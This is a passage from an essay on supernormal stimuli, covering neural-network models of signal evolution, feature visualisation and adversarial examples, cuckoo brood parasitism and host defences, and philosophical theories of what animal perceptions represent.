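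In Enquist and Arak's 1994 study, the signals evolved along with the networks. *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models* (Bullock and Cliff, 1996) describes the artificial eye as a grid of 49 cells, each with receptors for red, green and blue. The cells fed 15 units, which fed a single unit that gave a yes or no output. The network had to distinguish a pattern of 25 coloured squares from other patterns, wherever the pattern fell on the grid and whichever way it faced. Enquist and Arak repeatedly kept the networks that were best at recognising the signal and the signals that the networks recognised best. The signals became brightly coloured and symmetrical. Enquist and Arak concluded that symmetry in nature might be a by-product of the need to recognise things from different angles.

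Bullock and Cliff repeated the simulation 20 times and also got symmetrical signals. But Enquist and Arak had rotated the patterns only by quarter-turns. When Bullock and Cliff used 16 orientations, which is closer to what an animal sees, the signals drifted towards a single plain colour. Even signals that began with perfect left-right symmetry lost their structure. The networks favoured uniform patterns, and the symmetry had come from the choice of rotations.

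The bright colours may also have been an artefact of how the program handled mutations. Each colour value had to lie between 0 and 1, and the program cut off mutations at those limits, which tended to push colours to the extremes. Bullock and Cliff found that when they added random noise in a more usual way, the signals were only slightly more symmetrical than random patterns.

In *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, Stamp Dawkins and Guilford (1995) object that networks this small may not work like an animal's recognition system, and that their response to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses. They view more sophisticated networks more favorably, since these reproduce known properties of real visual systems.

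These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that the networks reveal which signals animals will prefer, since small changes to the set-up changed which form produced the strongest response. They are less damaging to the modest claim that training on some forms can produce a stronger response to others, because the egg calculation gives that result without a network.

### Images that excite a modern network

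With a large modern network, researchers don't have to guess which exaggerated forms to try. In feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, they keep the network's parameters fixed and change the picture. Starting from a random image, a computer works out how the activation a of a chosen unit would change if each pixel x were slightly brighter, and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

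x(new) = x(old) + ε × ∂a/∂x

Gradient ascent works like gradient descent, but it raises a number instead of lowering it. If that number is the activation of a unit in an artificial network, thousands of steps of gradient ascent on an image can produce one that activates the unit more than any photograph does.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that the plain version often gives fine-grained patterns that don't resemble anything in particular. When the researchers randomly altered the image after each step, which favours more natural patterns, the results showed exaggerated features of what they were looking for, such as cars, cats and horses. Only these constrained images look much like an ethologist's dummy. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-chosen constraints can introduce biases, so some of the resemblance may come from the researchers'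 choices.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared optimised images with a photograph of a face. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts activity across the human brain from what a person is seeing. They searched for grey images that would raise its prediction for the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other things, while keeping predicted activity elsewhere low. On a scale where zero is average activity, the best optimised image scored +0.339, compared with +0.080 for a photograph of a face, +0.039 for a line drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise. The optimised images contained recognisable parts of faces, such as eyes, noses and jaws.

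This is close to a giant egg for a network, but Bladon and Bent tested only one photograph and one drawing, so "four times as strong as a face" is a rough figure. They also measured only the model's predictions and did not show the images to anyone in a brain scanner. When they let the search use colour as well, the score rose only to +0.343, and the image acquired a fine texture that increased the model's response without looking any more like a face. The highest-scoring image was not the most face-like.

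TRIBE v2 has no goals, yet it responds more strongly to an exaggerated face than to a real one. A supernormal response can therefore come from a detector alone, so a gull's preference for a giant egg does not by itself show that the gull has a crude goal.

### Adversarial examples

The textures in the coloured images resemble adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a network give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) retells a well-known case in which researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Other adversarial examples are visible but meaningless to people. Stickers on a stop sign made a network classify it as a yield sign, and networks confidently categorise some "rubbish" images that look like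 nonsense to people.

Part of the explanation is that many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a network's output if they all push it the same way. Suppose that a unit adds up 100,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 increases the total by 10, though no single change is visible. Real networks have many layers and are not simple sums, but Buckner reports that, far from their training examples, they are linear enough for small differences to accumulate in this way.

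Adversarial examples and supernormal stimuli both exploit a rule on inputs where its past successes give no assurance that it will work. Tinbergen's dummies exaggerated visible features that normally marked the real thing. But a panda picture that a network classifies as a gibbon is an ordinary picture with a faint pattern added, and it doesn't look any more like a gibbon to us.

The faint patterns may still be informative. Buckner describes a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary photographs well. Networks trained on images without the features that people cannot recognise were harder to fool, but less accurate on ordinary photographs. The features that made networks vulnerable therefore also helped them classify images correctly, much as redness helps a gull chick find a bill.

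People can also see something in some of these images. Zhou and Firestone showed people rubbish images and asked which labels a computer would give them. For most of the images, people guessed right more often than they would by chance. In another experiment, altered pictures fooled people who saw them only briefly.

Some of the difference from animals may come from how researchers searched. Tinbergen cut out a handful of cardboard heads, each with a change that a person had thought of. A computer with access to a network's parameters can adjust every pixel at once, in whichever direction moves the network's output toward the desired result. Nobody could do this with a gull in the 1940s, so we can't learn from those experiments whether a pattern too faint for a person to see would make a gull roll a stone into its nest.

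## How cuckoos exploit skilled foster parents

A pair of reed warblers feeds a cuckoo chick for about 20 days in the nest and for another two weeks after it leaves (Davies 1999, *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*), whereas a gull chick's peck at a rod takes a moment. Brood parasitism is therefore the best animal candidate for a crude trigger that steers long and skilled behaviour, which the experiments with dummies did not provide.

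The feeding lasts a long time and is also flexible. For *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) filmed barn swallows, an occasional host of the common cuckoo, in north-eastern China. The parents made more feeding trips when they had more chicks, when the day was warmer and when the weather was good. In other species, parents also adjust their feeding to what their partner is doing. These adjustments don't require foresight, but they make feeding much more flexible than a fixed movement like rolling an egg.

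### How one chick gets a whole brood's food

A cuckoo chick is much larger than a warbler chick, but its size alone doesn't explain how much food it gets. In 1998 Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested the effect of size by replacing reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers fed it much less than they feed a cuckoo chick, and about as much as they would feed a single chick of their own.

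A brood of reed warblers makes about 3.6 begging calls a second and a lone cuckoo about 5.6, but a blackbird or thrush chick makes only about one. When the researchers played recordings of a cuckoo or a warbler brood through a loudspeaker beside a blackbird or thrush chick, the adult warblers fed the chick as much as they would a cuckoo. The same recordings also increased feeding at nests with ordinary warbler broods, but recordings of a single warbler chick did not, so the effect did not come from extra noise alone.

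A cuckoo chick calls faster than a whole brood of reed warblers but gets only as much food as a brood does. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, found that reed warblers combine the calls they hear with the area of open mouths, or gapes, they see in the nest. The two signals together are a better guide to the chicks' hunger than either alone. A cuckoo's single gape is large and bright but has less area than a brood's gapes combined, and the fast calling makes up for this.

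Some invented weights show how this could work. Suppose the parents score gape area and call rate separately and add the scores, and a full warbler brood gets 1 for each, or 2 in total. A cuckoo with half the brood's gape area gets 0.5 for its gape and about 1.56 for its calls (5.6 a second, against the brood's 3.6). Its total of 2.06 is almost the same as the brood's. A blackbird chick with the same gape area as the cuckoo and one call a second would get less than 0.8.

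On this account the cuckoo's call is exaggerated, but its whole display has about the same effect as a normal brood's. The evidence doesn't support popular accounts that describe the chick as irresistible. Davies points out that reed warblers can work harder than this, at least for a while, if someone adds chicks to their nest. He suggests that a cuckoo would gain little by demanding more food than its hosts can keep bringing. In 1998 Kilner and two colleagues described the call as an imitation of a brood, but a year later they concluded that the cuckoo succeeds by exploiting its hosts' existing sensitivities.

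Some cuckoo chicks adjust their calls to suit their hosts. A newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, sounds like the chicks of its usual host, the superb fairy-wren. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that when researchers move one to the nest of a buff-rumped thornbill, its calls become very similar to those of young thornbills over the following days. Begging can also work on unfamiliar adults. In an experiment described in *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults*, researchers moved young great spotted cuckoos that had left the nest to distant magpie territories. The cuckoos survived there, apparently because magpies that had not raised them fed them.

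Tian and colleagues found that cuckoo begging calls could reduce feeding by barn swallows, though they had expected the calls to increase it. They placed a speaker near each nest and compared feeding during an hour of silence, an hour of swallow begging and an hour of cuckoo begging, at 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and more than 40 in 2023. Males fed their chicks less often during cuckoo calls, whether the recorded cuckoo had been raised by Oriental reed warblers or by swallows. Females fed less often only during the calls of cuckoos raised by reed warblers.

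The experiment has some weaknesses. All the recordings of a swallow-raised cuckoo came from one chick, about 20 days old, which the researchers recorded with only a phone. The swallow calls were also a few decibels louder than the cuckoo calls. Most importantly, the researchers did not play the begging calls of any other unfamiliar species, so the swallows may have been wary of strange noises in general and not of cuckoos. Red-winged blackbirds, a North American species, do bring more food when they hear common cuckoo calls. The call can work on birds that have not evolved alongside the cuckoo, but it does not work on every species.

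### How carefully hosts judge eggs

Many birds that feed cuckoo chicks are good at detecting cuckoo eggs. In *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, Yan, Wang and Liang (2025) added eggs to the nests of Oriental reed warblers, one of the common cuckoo's favourite hosts. When a nest already held several warbler eggs, the birds rejected 86.7% of eggs that looked nothing like their own and 66.7% of poor imitations. They accepted every egg from another Oriental reed warbler.

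The birds did even better before they had laid any eggs, when they rejected all of the very different eggs and 83.3% of the poor imitations. They had no eggs of their own to compare these with, so they must have had a template, a learned or inborn standard for what an egg should look like. They still accepted eggs of their own species at this stage, which suggests that they were judging eggs by appearance and not just rejecting any that arrived too early.

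*Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage* found that the warblers reject foreign eggs about as readily when they have chicks as when they are incubating. So a general loss of discrimination at hatching cannot explain why hosts feed cuckoo chicks.

Eurasian reed warblers use more than an egg's appearance to decide whether to reject it. In experiments by Davies and Michael Brooke, they were more likely to reject a well-matched model egg if it appeared at dawn, when warblers lay, than if it appeared in the afternoon, when they are more often away. They also rejected more eggs after seeing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. A cuckoo lays in the afternoon and spends less than ten seconds at the nest, so the hosts have little chance to see her. Adult warblers attack cuckoos near the nest but mob hawks from a safe distance, and they stop attacking cuckoos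 once their own young have left the nest.

These defences probably evolved because of cuckoos. Davies reports that small birds unsuitable as cuckoo hosts, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks seeds, reject few or no odd eggs.

Even good judges of eggs can rely on simple rules, though. Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, review evidence that several hosts reject browner eggs more readily than more blue-green ones, even when both differ equally from their own. Such a bird is sensitive to colour but checks for differences in only one direction, so it could accept a blue-green foreign egg however much that egg differed from its own.

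Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995), in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, found another limit in great reed warblers in central Japan. Soon after a female laid each egg, they replaced it with a host egg painted dark brown, until the whole clutch was brown. Females that bred early in the season, who were older on average, usually rejected the brown eggs. But they removed the eggs first and abandoned the nest only once it was empty, although leaving immediately would have saved time. They kept using a procedure that works well for a single foreign egg, even though the whole clutch was foreign. The researchers explain that nothing in nature replaces a great reed warbler's entire clutch.

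### Hosts that abandon cuckoo chicks

Davies wrote in 1999 that even hosts that reject odd eggs never reject a common cuckoo chick. Field studies have since found hosts that reject chicks of the common cuckoo and of its Australian relatives.

The superb fairy-wren is a small Australian songbird. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner's *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* reports that fairy-wrens abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and 100% of those with a lone shining bronze-cuckoo chick, but never abandoned their own broods. The Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo specialises in fairy-wrens, whereas the shining bronze-cuckoo uses them only occasionally. Langmore and colleagues suggest that rejection by hosts has led bronze-cuckoo chicks to evolve a closer resemblance to the hosts' own young, which would explain why fairy-wrens abandon the specialist's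 chicks less often.

Gerygones, another group of small songbirds, go further and remove the cuckoo chick from the nest. *Ejecting chick cheats* (Grim 2011) describes two studies with video of gerygones picking up living little bronze-cuckoo chicks in their beaks and carrying out the removal. The samples were small, and in one study the hosts made many mistakes. In the other, however, they removed the cuckoo almost immediately after it hatched, early enough to save their own brood.

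In 2003 Tomáš Grim and colleagues reported that Eurasian reed warblers at a site in the Czech Republic deserted about 15% of cuckoo chicks. These warblers accepted any chick that researchers put in their nests, so they did not seem to recognise the cuckoo as foreign. In *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, Grim (2006) tested three other explanations for the desertions: the parents might be exhausted, they might distrust a nest with only one chick, or they might stop caring for any brood that stays too long.

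Grim swapped warbler broods of different ages between nests. Parents that received chicks younger than their own had to feed them for several days longer than usual, and parents that received older chicks could stop early. Some broods had four chicks and others had one. Parents deserted 6 of the 27 broods that needed longer feeding and none of the 78 others.

Parents deserted 3 of 13 prolonged four-chick broods and 3 of 14 prolonged single chicks. If exhaustion were the cause, they should have deserted the four-chick broods more often, because four chicks need about four times as much food as one. Six desertions are too few to rule out a modest difference, but the single chicks are still strong evidence against exhaustion, because even with the extra days they needed less than half as much food as a normal brood. Parents did not desert single chicks that stayed for the usual time, so having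 only one chick was not the cue either. The best explanation is that some warblers stop feeding after a certain number of days. Grim suggests that a hormone that supports parental care may fall on a schedule.

Young reed warblers leave the nest after 11 or 12 days, but a cuckoo probably cannot leave before 16 or 17. A host with a time limit on care can therefore stop raising a cuckoo without recognising how it looks or sounds. This cue is very crude, but it would be hard for a cuckoo to exploit. Grim argues that cuckoo chicks in reed warbler nests already grow as fast as their hosts can feed them, so they cannot evolve to leave sooner. The same bird can have one crude rule that the cuckoo exploits and another that sometimes defeats it. Most pairs at the Czech site still raised their cuckoo, and few researchers elsewhere have followed cuckoo chicks until they leave the nest, so nobody knows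 how common the time limit is.

### Evolutionary lag and equilibrium

Biologists have two main explanations for why so many hosts accept foreign eggs and chicks. According to the lag hypothesis, hosts would do better to reject them but have not yet evolved to do so. According to the equilibrium hypothesis, rejection has its own disadvantages, and hosts that accept do at least as well as hosts that reject. Acceptance is a defect that should disappear with time under the lag hypothesis, whereas under the equilibrium hypothesis it is a reasonable policy that should persist unless the disadvantages change.

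The best evidence for lag comes from the brown-headed cowbird, a North American brood parasite. Cowbirds have spread widely in the last two hundred years as people cleared forests, and have met many new hosts. Davies describes an analysis by Hosoi and Rothstein that compared grassland and scrub birds, which are old hosts, with forest birds, which are new ones. The old hosts rejected more cowbird eggs, even when the analysis allowed for how many young each species lost to cowbirds. Among the old hosts, those that lost more young also rejected more eggs. The new hosts showed no such pattern, as expected if they have not had time to adapt.

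Other cases fit equilibrium better. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, cuckoos laid in 22% of reed warbler nests in 1985 but in only 2 to 6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected odd-looking model eggs fell from 75% to 25%. According to Davies, genetic change could not have happened so fast, so individual birds were probably adjusting to the danger. A warbler that accepted an odd egg in 1997 may therefore still have been able to reject it.

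A parasite can also discourage rejection by retaliating. Great spotted cuckoos destroy the clutches of magpies that have removed a cuckoo egg, and Ruiz-Raya and Soler report that these magpies later accept more cuckoo eggs. Acceptance makes sense for magpies because some of their own young can survive alongside a great spotted cuckoo, but it would not for reed warblers, because the common cuckoo leaves them no young to protect.

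Rejection can limit its own spread. As more hosts reject eggs, cuckoos become rarer, and below a certain rate of parasitism rejecters lose more through their mistakes than they gain by avoiding cuckoos. Takasu and colleagues modelled this in 1993 and found that a population could settle into a stable mixture of birds that reject and birds that accept. Davies concludes that some hosts are at equilibrium and others are still evolving defences.

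Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed the lag explanation for chicks. They argued that egg rejection should evolve faster than chick rejection because it saves more, since a cuckoo chick has usually destroyed the rest of the brood by the time the host sees it growing in the nest. Hosts might therefore have evolved to reject eggs but not yet chicks. Lotem and colleagues object that 31 of the 33 great reed warblers they tested rejected a dark brown egg. They argue that if egg rejection has already spread through almost the whole population, at least some chick rejection should have had time to evolve too.

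Grim argues that good egg rejection slows the evolution of chick rejection. Suppose cuckoos lay in 20% of nests and hosts remove four-fifths of the cuckoo eggs. Only 4% of nests will then contain a cuckoo chick, so the ability to recognise one will rarely help. This explanation fits gerygones, which accept the little bronze-cuckoo's dark eggs, perhaps because they cannot see them well inside their dark, domed nests. Gerygones therefore meet more cuckoo chicks, which they throw out of the nest.

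### When it pays to reject an egg

Suppose a bird has some reason to suspect an egg. Let q be the probability that the egg is foreign, B the benefit of rejecting a foreign egg, and C the cost of rejecting one of its own. On average, rejecting the egg gains qB and loses (1 − q)C. Rejection therefore pays when

qB > (1 − q)C

which is the same as

q > C/(B + C)

If rejecting one of its own eggs harms the bird as much as rejecting a foreign egg helps it, the bird should reject an egg only when it is more likely than not to be foreign. If the harm is a quarter as large as the benefit, the threshold falls to a 20% chance that the egg is foreign. A bird that follows this rule will accept some foreign eggs that it has reason to suspect, because rejecting every doubtful egg would mean losing too many of its own.

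Davies gives figures for reed warblers and well-matched cuckoo eggs. A pair that accepts a cuckoo egg raises none of its own young. A pair that tries to reject it picks the wrong egg 30% of the time, and when it picks the right one it breaks half an egg of its own on average. It therefore keeps an average of 1.75 eggs, so B is 1.75. A pair without a cuckoo egg keeps all four eggs if it does nothing and about 3.6 if it tries to reject one, so C is 0.4. The threshold is 0.4/(1.75 + 0.4), or about 19%.

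Cuckoos lay in about 6% of reed warbler nests across Britain, so a pair with no other evidence of a cuckoo should accept a well-matched egg. In experiments, reed warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs. When they had seen a stuffed cuckoo at the nest, which should greatly increase the probability that one of the eggs is a cuckoo's, they rejected 56% of them. The change is in the predicted direction, but Davies cautions that this is not a precise test, because nobody knows how warblers estimate their risk.

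Experience can also change the estimate. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe an experiment in which great reed warblers rejected more near-perfect imitations if they had recently found an obviously foreign egg in their nest. Such an egg is good evidence that cuckoos are nearby.

Lotem and colleagues made a similar calculation for great reed warblers, in which the harm from rejecting eggs depends on how often the birds make mistakes. With a clutch of four and parasitism at 20%, accepting cuckoo eggs is the better policy only if a bird that tries to reject them would make a mistake more than 43% of the time. At 5% parasitism, the threshold falls to 14%. The researchers saw very few mistakes, but most of the birds that rejected eggs were experienced. They could not measure how often young females would make mistakes if they tried to reject eggs, so they do not claim to have shown that acceptance is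 the best policy for young females.

With chicks, a correct rejection usually brings a smaller benefit and a mistaken one a larger loss. Once a common cuckoo chick has emptied the nest, the parents' own brood is gone, so rejecting the cuckoo only saves them some weeks of work and perhaps gives them time to nest again. If they reject their own brood by mistake, they lose all of it. If a correct rejection is worth half a brood and a mistake loses a whole one, the threshold is 1/(0.5 + 1), or 67%.

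This is a high threshold, but not high enough to explain why warblers feed cuckoos. A cuckoo chick looks so different from a young warbler that a warbler should be nearly certain the chick isn't its own, provided it knows what its own young look like. But it is hard for a warbler to learn what its young look like.

### Why learning to recognise chicks can backfire

Many birds seem to learn what their eggs look like from their first clutch. This works fairly well even if a cuckoo has laid in the nest, because most of the eggs are still the bird's own. The bird learns to accept both kinds, which leaves it vulnerable to similar cuckoo eggs later, but it will not reject its own.

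In 1993 Arnon Lotem pointed out that the same method would be disastrous with common cuckoo chicks. If a cuckoo hatches in a warbler's first nest, it is soon the only chick there. A warbler that learned from this brood would mistake cuckoos for its own young and reject its real chicks for the rest of its life.

*How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* (2020) distinguishes perceptual errors, in which an animal cannot tell two things apart, from template errors, in which it compares them with the wrong standard. If a warbler had learned the wrong template, better eyesight would only make it reject its own young more reliably.

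A simplified model, with round numbers that are not Lotem's, shows how much this matters. Suppose each pair has three broods in its life, and a cuckoo has a 20% chance of taking over each nest. A successful brood is worth 1 and raising a cuckoo is worth 0. Rejecting a cuckoo chick frees time and effort worth half a brood. A pair that has learned the wrong template rejects all its own young, including any replacement brood, and gets nothing.

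A pair that accepts every chick gets 0.8 of a brood from each nest on average, or 2.4 broods in total. Of the pairs that learn from their first brood, four-fifths see their own young first. They get 1 from that brood and an average of 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9 from each of the next two, for a total of 2.8. The other fifth see a cuckoo first and get nothing from any brood. The average for pairs that learn is therefore 0.8 × 2.8 = 2.24 broods, less than the 2.4 from accepting every chick.

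| Policy | Own young in first nest (80% of pairs) | Cuckoo in first nest (20% of pairs) | Average broods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every chick | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.40 |
| Learn chicks from the first brood | 2.8 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Learn eggs from the first clutch | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.56 |

The last row assumes that rejecting a cuckoo egg also saves half a brood, although it would usually save more. Learning eggs does better than learning chicks only because an unlucky pair learns to accept its own eggs as well as the cuckoo's. So it still raises its own young in later nests without a cuckoo, unlike a pair that has learned the wrong chick.

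The result for chicks does not depend on the 20% rate of parasitism. In each later nest, learning helps if the pair saw its own young first and now has a cuckoo (probability 0.8 × 0.2). It does harm if the pair saw a cuckoo first and now has its own young (probability 0.2 × 0.8). These probabilities are equal at any rate of parasitism. Learning therefore does more harm than good whenever rejecting a cuckoo saves less than a whole brood, and the net harm grows with the number of broods per lifetime.

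American coots show that birds can learn to treat the wrong chicks as their own. Coots often lay in each other's nests, and the foreign chicks grow up with the hosts' own. Shizuka and Lyon (2010), in *Coots Use Hatch Order to Learn to Recognize and Reject*, found that parents use hatching order to learn which chicks are theirs. According to Science News, when the researchers arranged for foreign chicks to arrive first, the parents discriminated against their own young. When a foreign chick and one of their own arrived first together, the two kinds did equally well. Learning can work for coots because hatching order is normally a good guide, which a reed warbler with a lone cuckoo doesn't have.

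Lotem's argument also predicts that parasites will look more like their hosts' chicks when the two grow up together, because hosts benefit from learning to recognise their own chicks only in that case. Davies reports that this is broadly true. The parasitic *Vidua* finches of Africa, for example, share the nest with the hosts' young and have much the same mouth colours and patterns.

Grim's serious objection is that Lotem's argument applies only if recognition is learned. In many species, birds in their first breeding year already reject foreign eggs, which suggests that some recognition may be inborn. In the simplified model, a pair with a perfect inborn template would get 0.9 broods from every nest, or 2.7 in total, which is more than a pair that accepts every chick would get. The fairy-wrens and gerygones also show that hosts can evolve ways to reject cuckoo chicks that destroy the rest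 of the brood. Lotem's argument therefore cannot explain every case in which hosts accept cuckoo chicks, and reed warblers might one day evolve a way to reject them.

Parents could instead use a time limit and desert any overdue chick, which needs no template. If this saved even a tenth of a brood, and the parents never deserted their own chicks, the average would rise from 2.4 to 2.46. The improvement is small because the parents have already lost their brood and about two weeks of work to the cuckoo.

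If a bird can only learn what its young look like from its first brood, though, it does better to feed any chick that begs in its nest. In the model, birds that follow this crude rule lose one nest in five to cuckoos, but more selective birds would leave fewer young. A crude trigger is therefore not enough to show that selection has done a poor job. We also cannot tell from it whether the warbler wants to fill a mouth or to raise its young.

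## Telling a mistaken perception from a narrow goal

There are still three possible explanations for why a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick. The bird may want to raise its own young and mistake the cuckoo for one of them. It may want only to fill open mouths. Or it may want nothing, and open mouths and begging calls trigger its feeding.

### What each reading predicts

Better information would correct a mistaken perception, but it would not broaden a narrow goal. It would affect a routine only if the routine includes a check that responds to that information.

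Suppose a bird feeds ten chicks over its life, eight of its own and two cuckoos. It might feed the cuckoos because it wants its own young to thrive and mistakes the cuckoos for them, or because it just wants to fill open mouths. If it became able to tell the chicks apart perfectly, it would feed only its own eight in the first case and all ten in the second. The same ambiguity arises in experiments on AI systems.

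A warbler already sees the cuckoo chick at close range for weeks, so it may instead lack a correct template for recognizing its own young. An experimenter could test this by giving cuckoo chicks to pairs that have raised a brood of their own and to pairs that have never seen their own young, then comparing how the two groups respond.

To see what such a test could add, compare how probable each reading makes the result:

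new odds = old odds × P(result if misidentification) / P(result if narrow end)

An ordinary warbler would almost certainly feed a cuckoo under either reading, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose that experienced pairs would desert the cuckoo 60% of the time if they wanted to feed their own young, and 5% of the time if they wanted to fill gapes. One desertion would then multiply the odds in favour of misidentification by 12. One pair that kept feeding would divide them by only about 2.4, because a bird that wants to feed its own young may also keep feeding the cuckoo if it hasn't learned what its young look like.

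The case of the American coots comes close to this test. When foreign chicks arrived first, the coots turned against their own young. Both kinds of chick needed food, so a coot that wanted only to feed open beaks would have had no reason to treat them differently. A routine could still explain this behavior if one of its steps compares each chick with a learned template.

An experimenter can also change what the bird has to do:

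| Change | Misidentification | Narrow end | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bird learns that the chick is not its own | Stops feeding | Keeps feeding | Keeps feeding, unless the routine includes a check |
| Something blocks the usual way to the chick | Looks for another way | Looks for another way | Repeats the usual movements or stops |
| A chick of another species begs behind a door that the bird could learn to open | Learns to open it only if it takes the chick for its own | Learns to open it | Does not learn to open it |

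No single row is enough. A blocked path can separate a routine from an end, but it cannot show what the end is.

### The frog that snaps at small dark things

A frog snaps at anything suitably small, dark and moving. In a pond, such things are often flies, so the frog gets fed, but it will also snap at a pellet flicked past it. Philosophers have long argued over whether the frog in this simpler case has mistaken the pellet for food or has correctly detected something small, dark and moving.

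The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out the main answers. Teleological theories hold that what a mental state represents depends on its function, usually what natural selection favoured it for doing. Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that functions cannot determine what a state represents. Suppose, unrealistically, that all the flies in the frog's surroundings are small, dark and moving, and that nothing else is. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things would then eat the same meals and leave equally many offspring. We could describe the function of the frog's detector either way, so what its state represents would depend on our choice of words.

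The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped the animal's ancestors survive, so only pumping is its function. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this doesn't settle the frog's case. Detecting small, dark, moving things and swallowing food both helped ancestral frogs survive, because the first led to the second.

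Ruth Millikan works out what a signal means by looking at the part of the animal that uses it. The frog's visual system signals its prey-catching system, whose function is to feed the frog. In the past, that system succeeded only when there was food where the frog snapped. Millikan concludes that the signal means "there is frog food here", so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error. Critics object that this method makes the meaning too specific. An infected fly would not have benefited the frog either, so the signal might have to mean "there is uninfected frog food here".

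Karen Neander works out what the signal means from what causes it. Selection can favour a sensitivity only if some animals have it, and no frog's visual system responds to nutritional value. On her theory, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has perceived it correctly. Frogs can still make errors; for example, one with a damaged brain may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

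Fred Dretske's answer depends on whether the animal can learn. He holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. His example of a hard case is ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them steer them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can steer them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. It is unclear whether the magnets then misrepresent where the oxygen is or correctly represent the local magnetic field.

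In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature represents the more distant thing, such as the lack of oxygen, only if it can keep learning new cues to it, because then no fixed list of cues could be what its state represents. By this standard, a frog with one fixed prey detector doesn't definitely represent food. The requirement also seems to exclude inborn perception, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general rule, though he still thought learning was necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

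Millikan's method might imply that the warbler misrepresents a begging cuckoo as its own hungry chick, since its ancestors benefited from feeding their own chicks. Neander's would imply that the warbler has correctly detected a gape and fast calls. But the warbler would behave the same way whichever theory was right, so a theory of what a perception means is not enough to predict what the animal would do with better information.

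Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* comes closer to a test. He argues that theories based on an animal's past have trouble giving its states definite contents while also allowing for mistakes, and he ties content to the errors that the agent itself can detect. A frog that spat out pellets and soon stopped snapping at them would be treating its earlier snaps as mistakes. If it kept snapping at them, we would have less reason to say that it had been looking for food.

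Paul Pietroski applies the problem to what animals want in a thought experiment about the kimu, imaginary creatures that used to be colour-blind. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy, so each morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in the direction of the red thing. Pietroski replies that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it.

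The flag test shows that the kimu cannot recognise snorf, but a kimu that wanted safety and took red as a sign of it would also walk up to the flag. A better test would be to teach the kimu about snorf and then remove all the snorf from the valley. If the kimu still climbed the hill for the sunrise, they would be pursuing red for its own sake, since kimu that wanted only safety would stop.

### Detecting with one cue or many

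*The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) summarises the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account, which distinguishes animals by how they detect things. A detection system links a single cue to a specific response. A cockroach runs when hairs on its body register a gust of air, which may come from a striking toad. Such systems take few resources to build and run, but other animals can exploit them. Some predators copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and parasitic beetles get food from ants by mimicking the ants' signals.

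Robust tracking means using several cues to follow one thing, as reed warblers do when they judge eggs. Sterelny expects selection to favour it where single cues are unreliable, especially where other animals gain by faking them, if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

The number of cues an animal uses is evidence of how it detects something, not of what it wants. Reed warblers use many cues to judge eggs and far fewer to judge chicks, but it would be strange to conclude that they want their own eggs and then, once the eggs hatch, want only to feed open mouths. The difficulty of learning to recognise a chick better explains the difference. An animal could also use a dozen cues to track something worthless.

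Sterelny's account of responses is more relevant to an animal's goals. An animal has response breadth if it can react to the same thing in several ways. Sterelny calls the combination of response breadth and robust tracking a decoupled representation, an internal state that tracks part of the world but isn't tied to one particular behaviour. Papineau's *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* (2004) proposes a different test, which is whether the same perception leads to different behaviour when the animal wants different things. An animal that sees a fruit tree might rest in its shade when hot and climb it when hungry.

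Frogs seem to fail Papineau's test. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape from threats, and damage to the visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others intact. The signal that leads to snapping apparently leads to nothing else. The routine reading therefore fits the frog well, and asking whether it wants flies or dark specks may assume too much.

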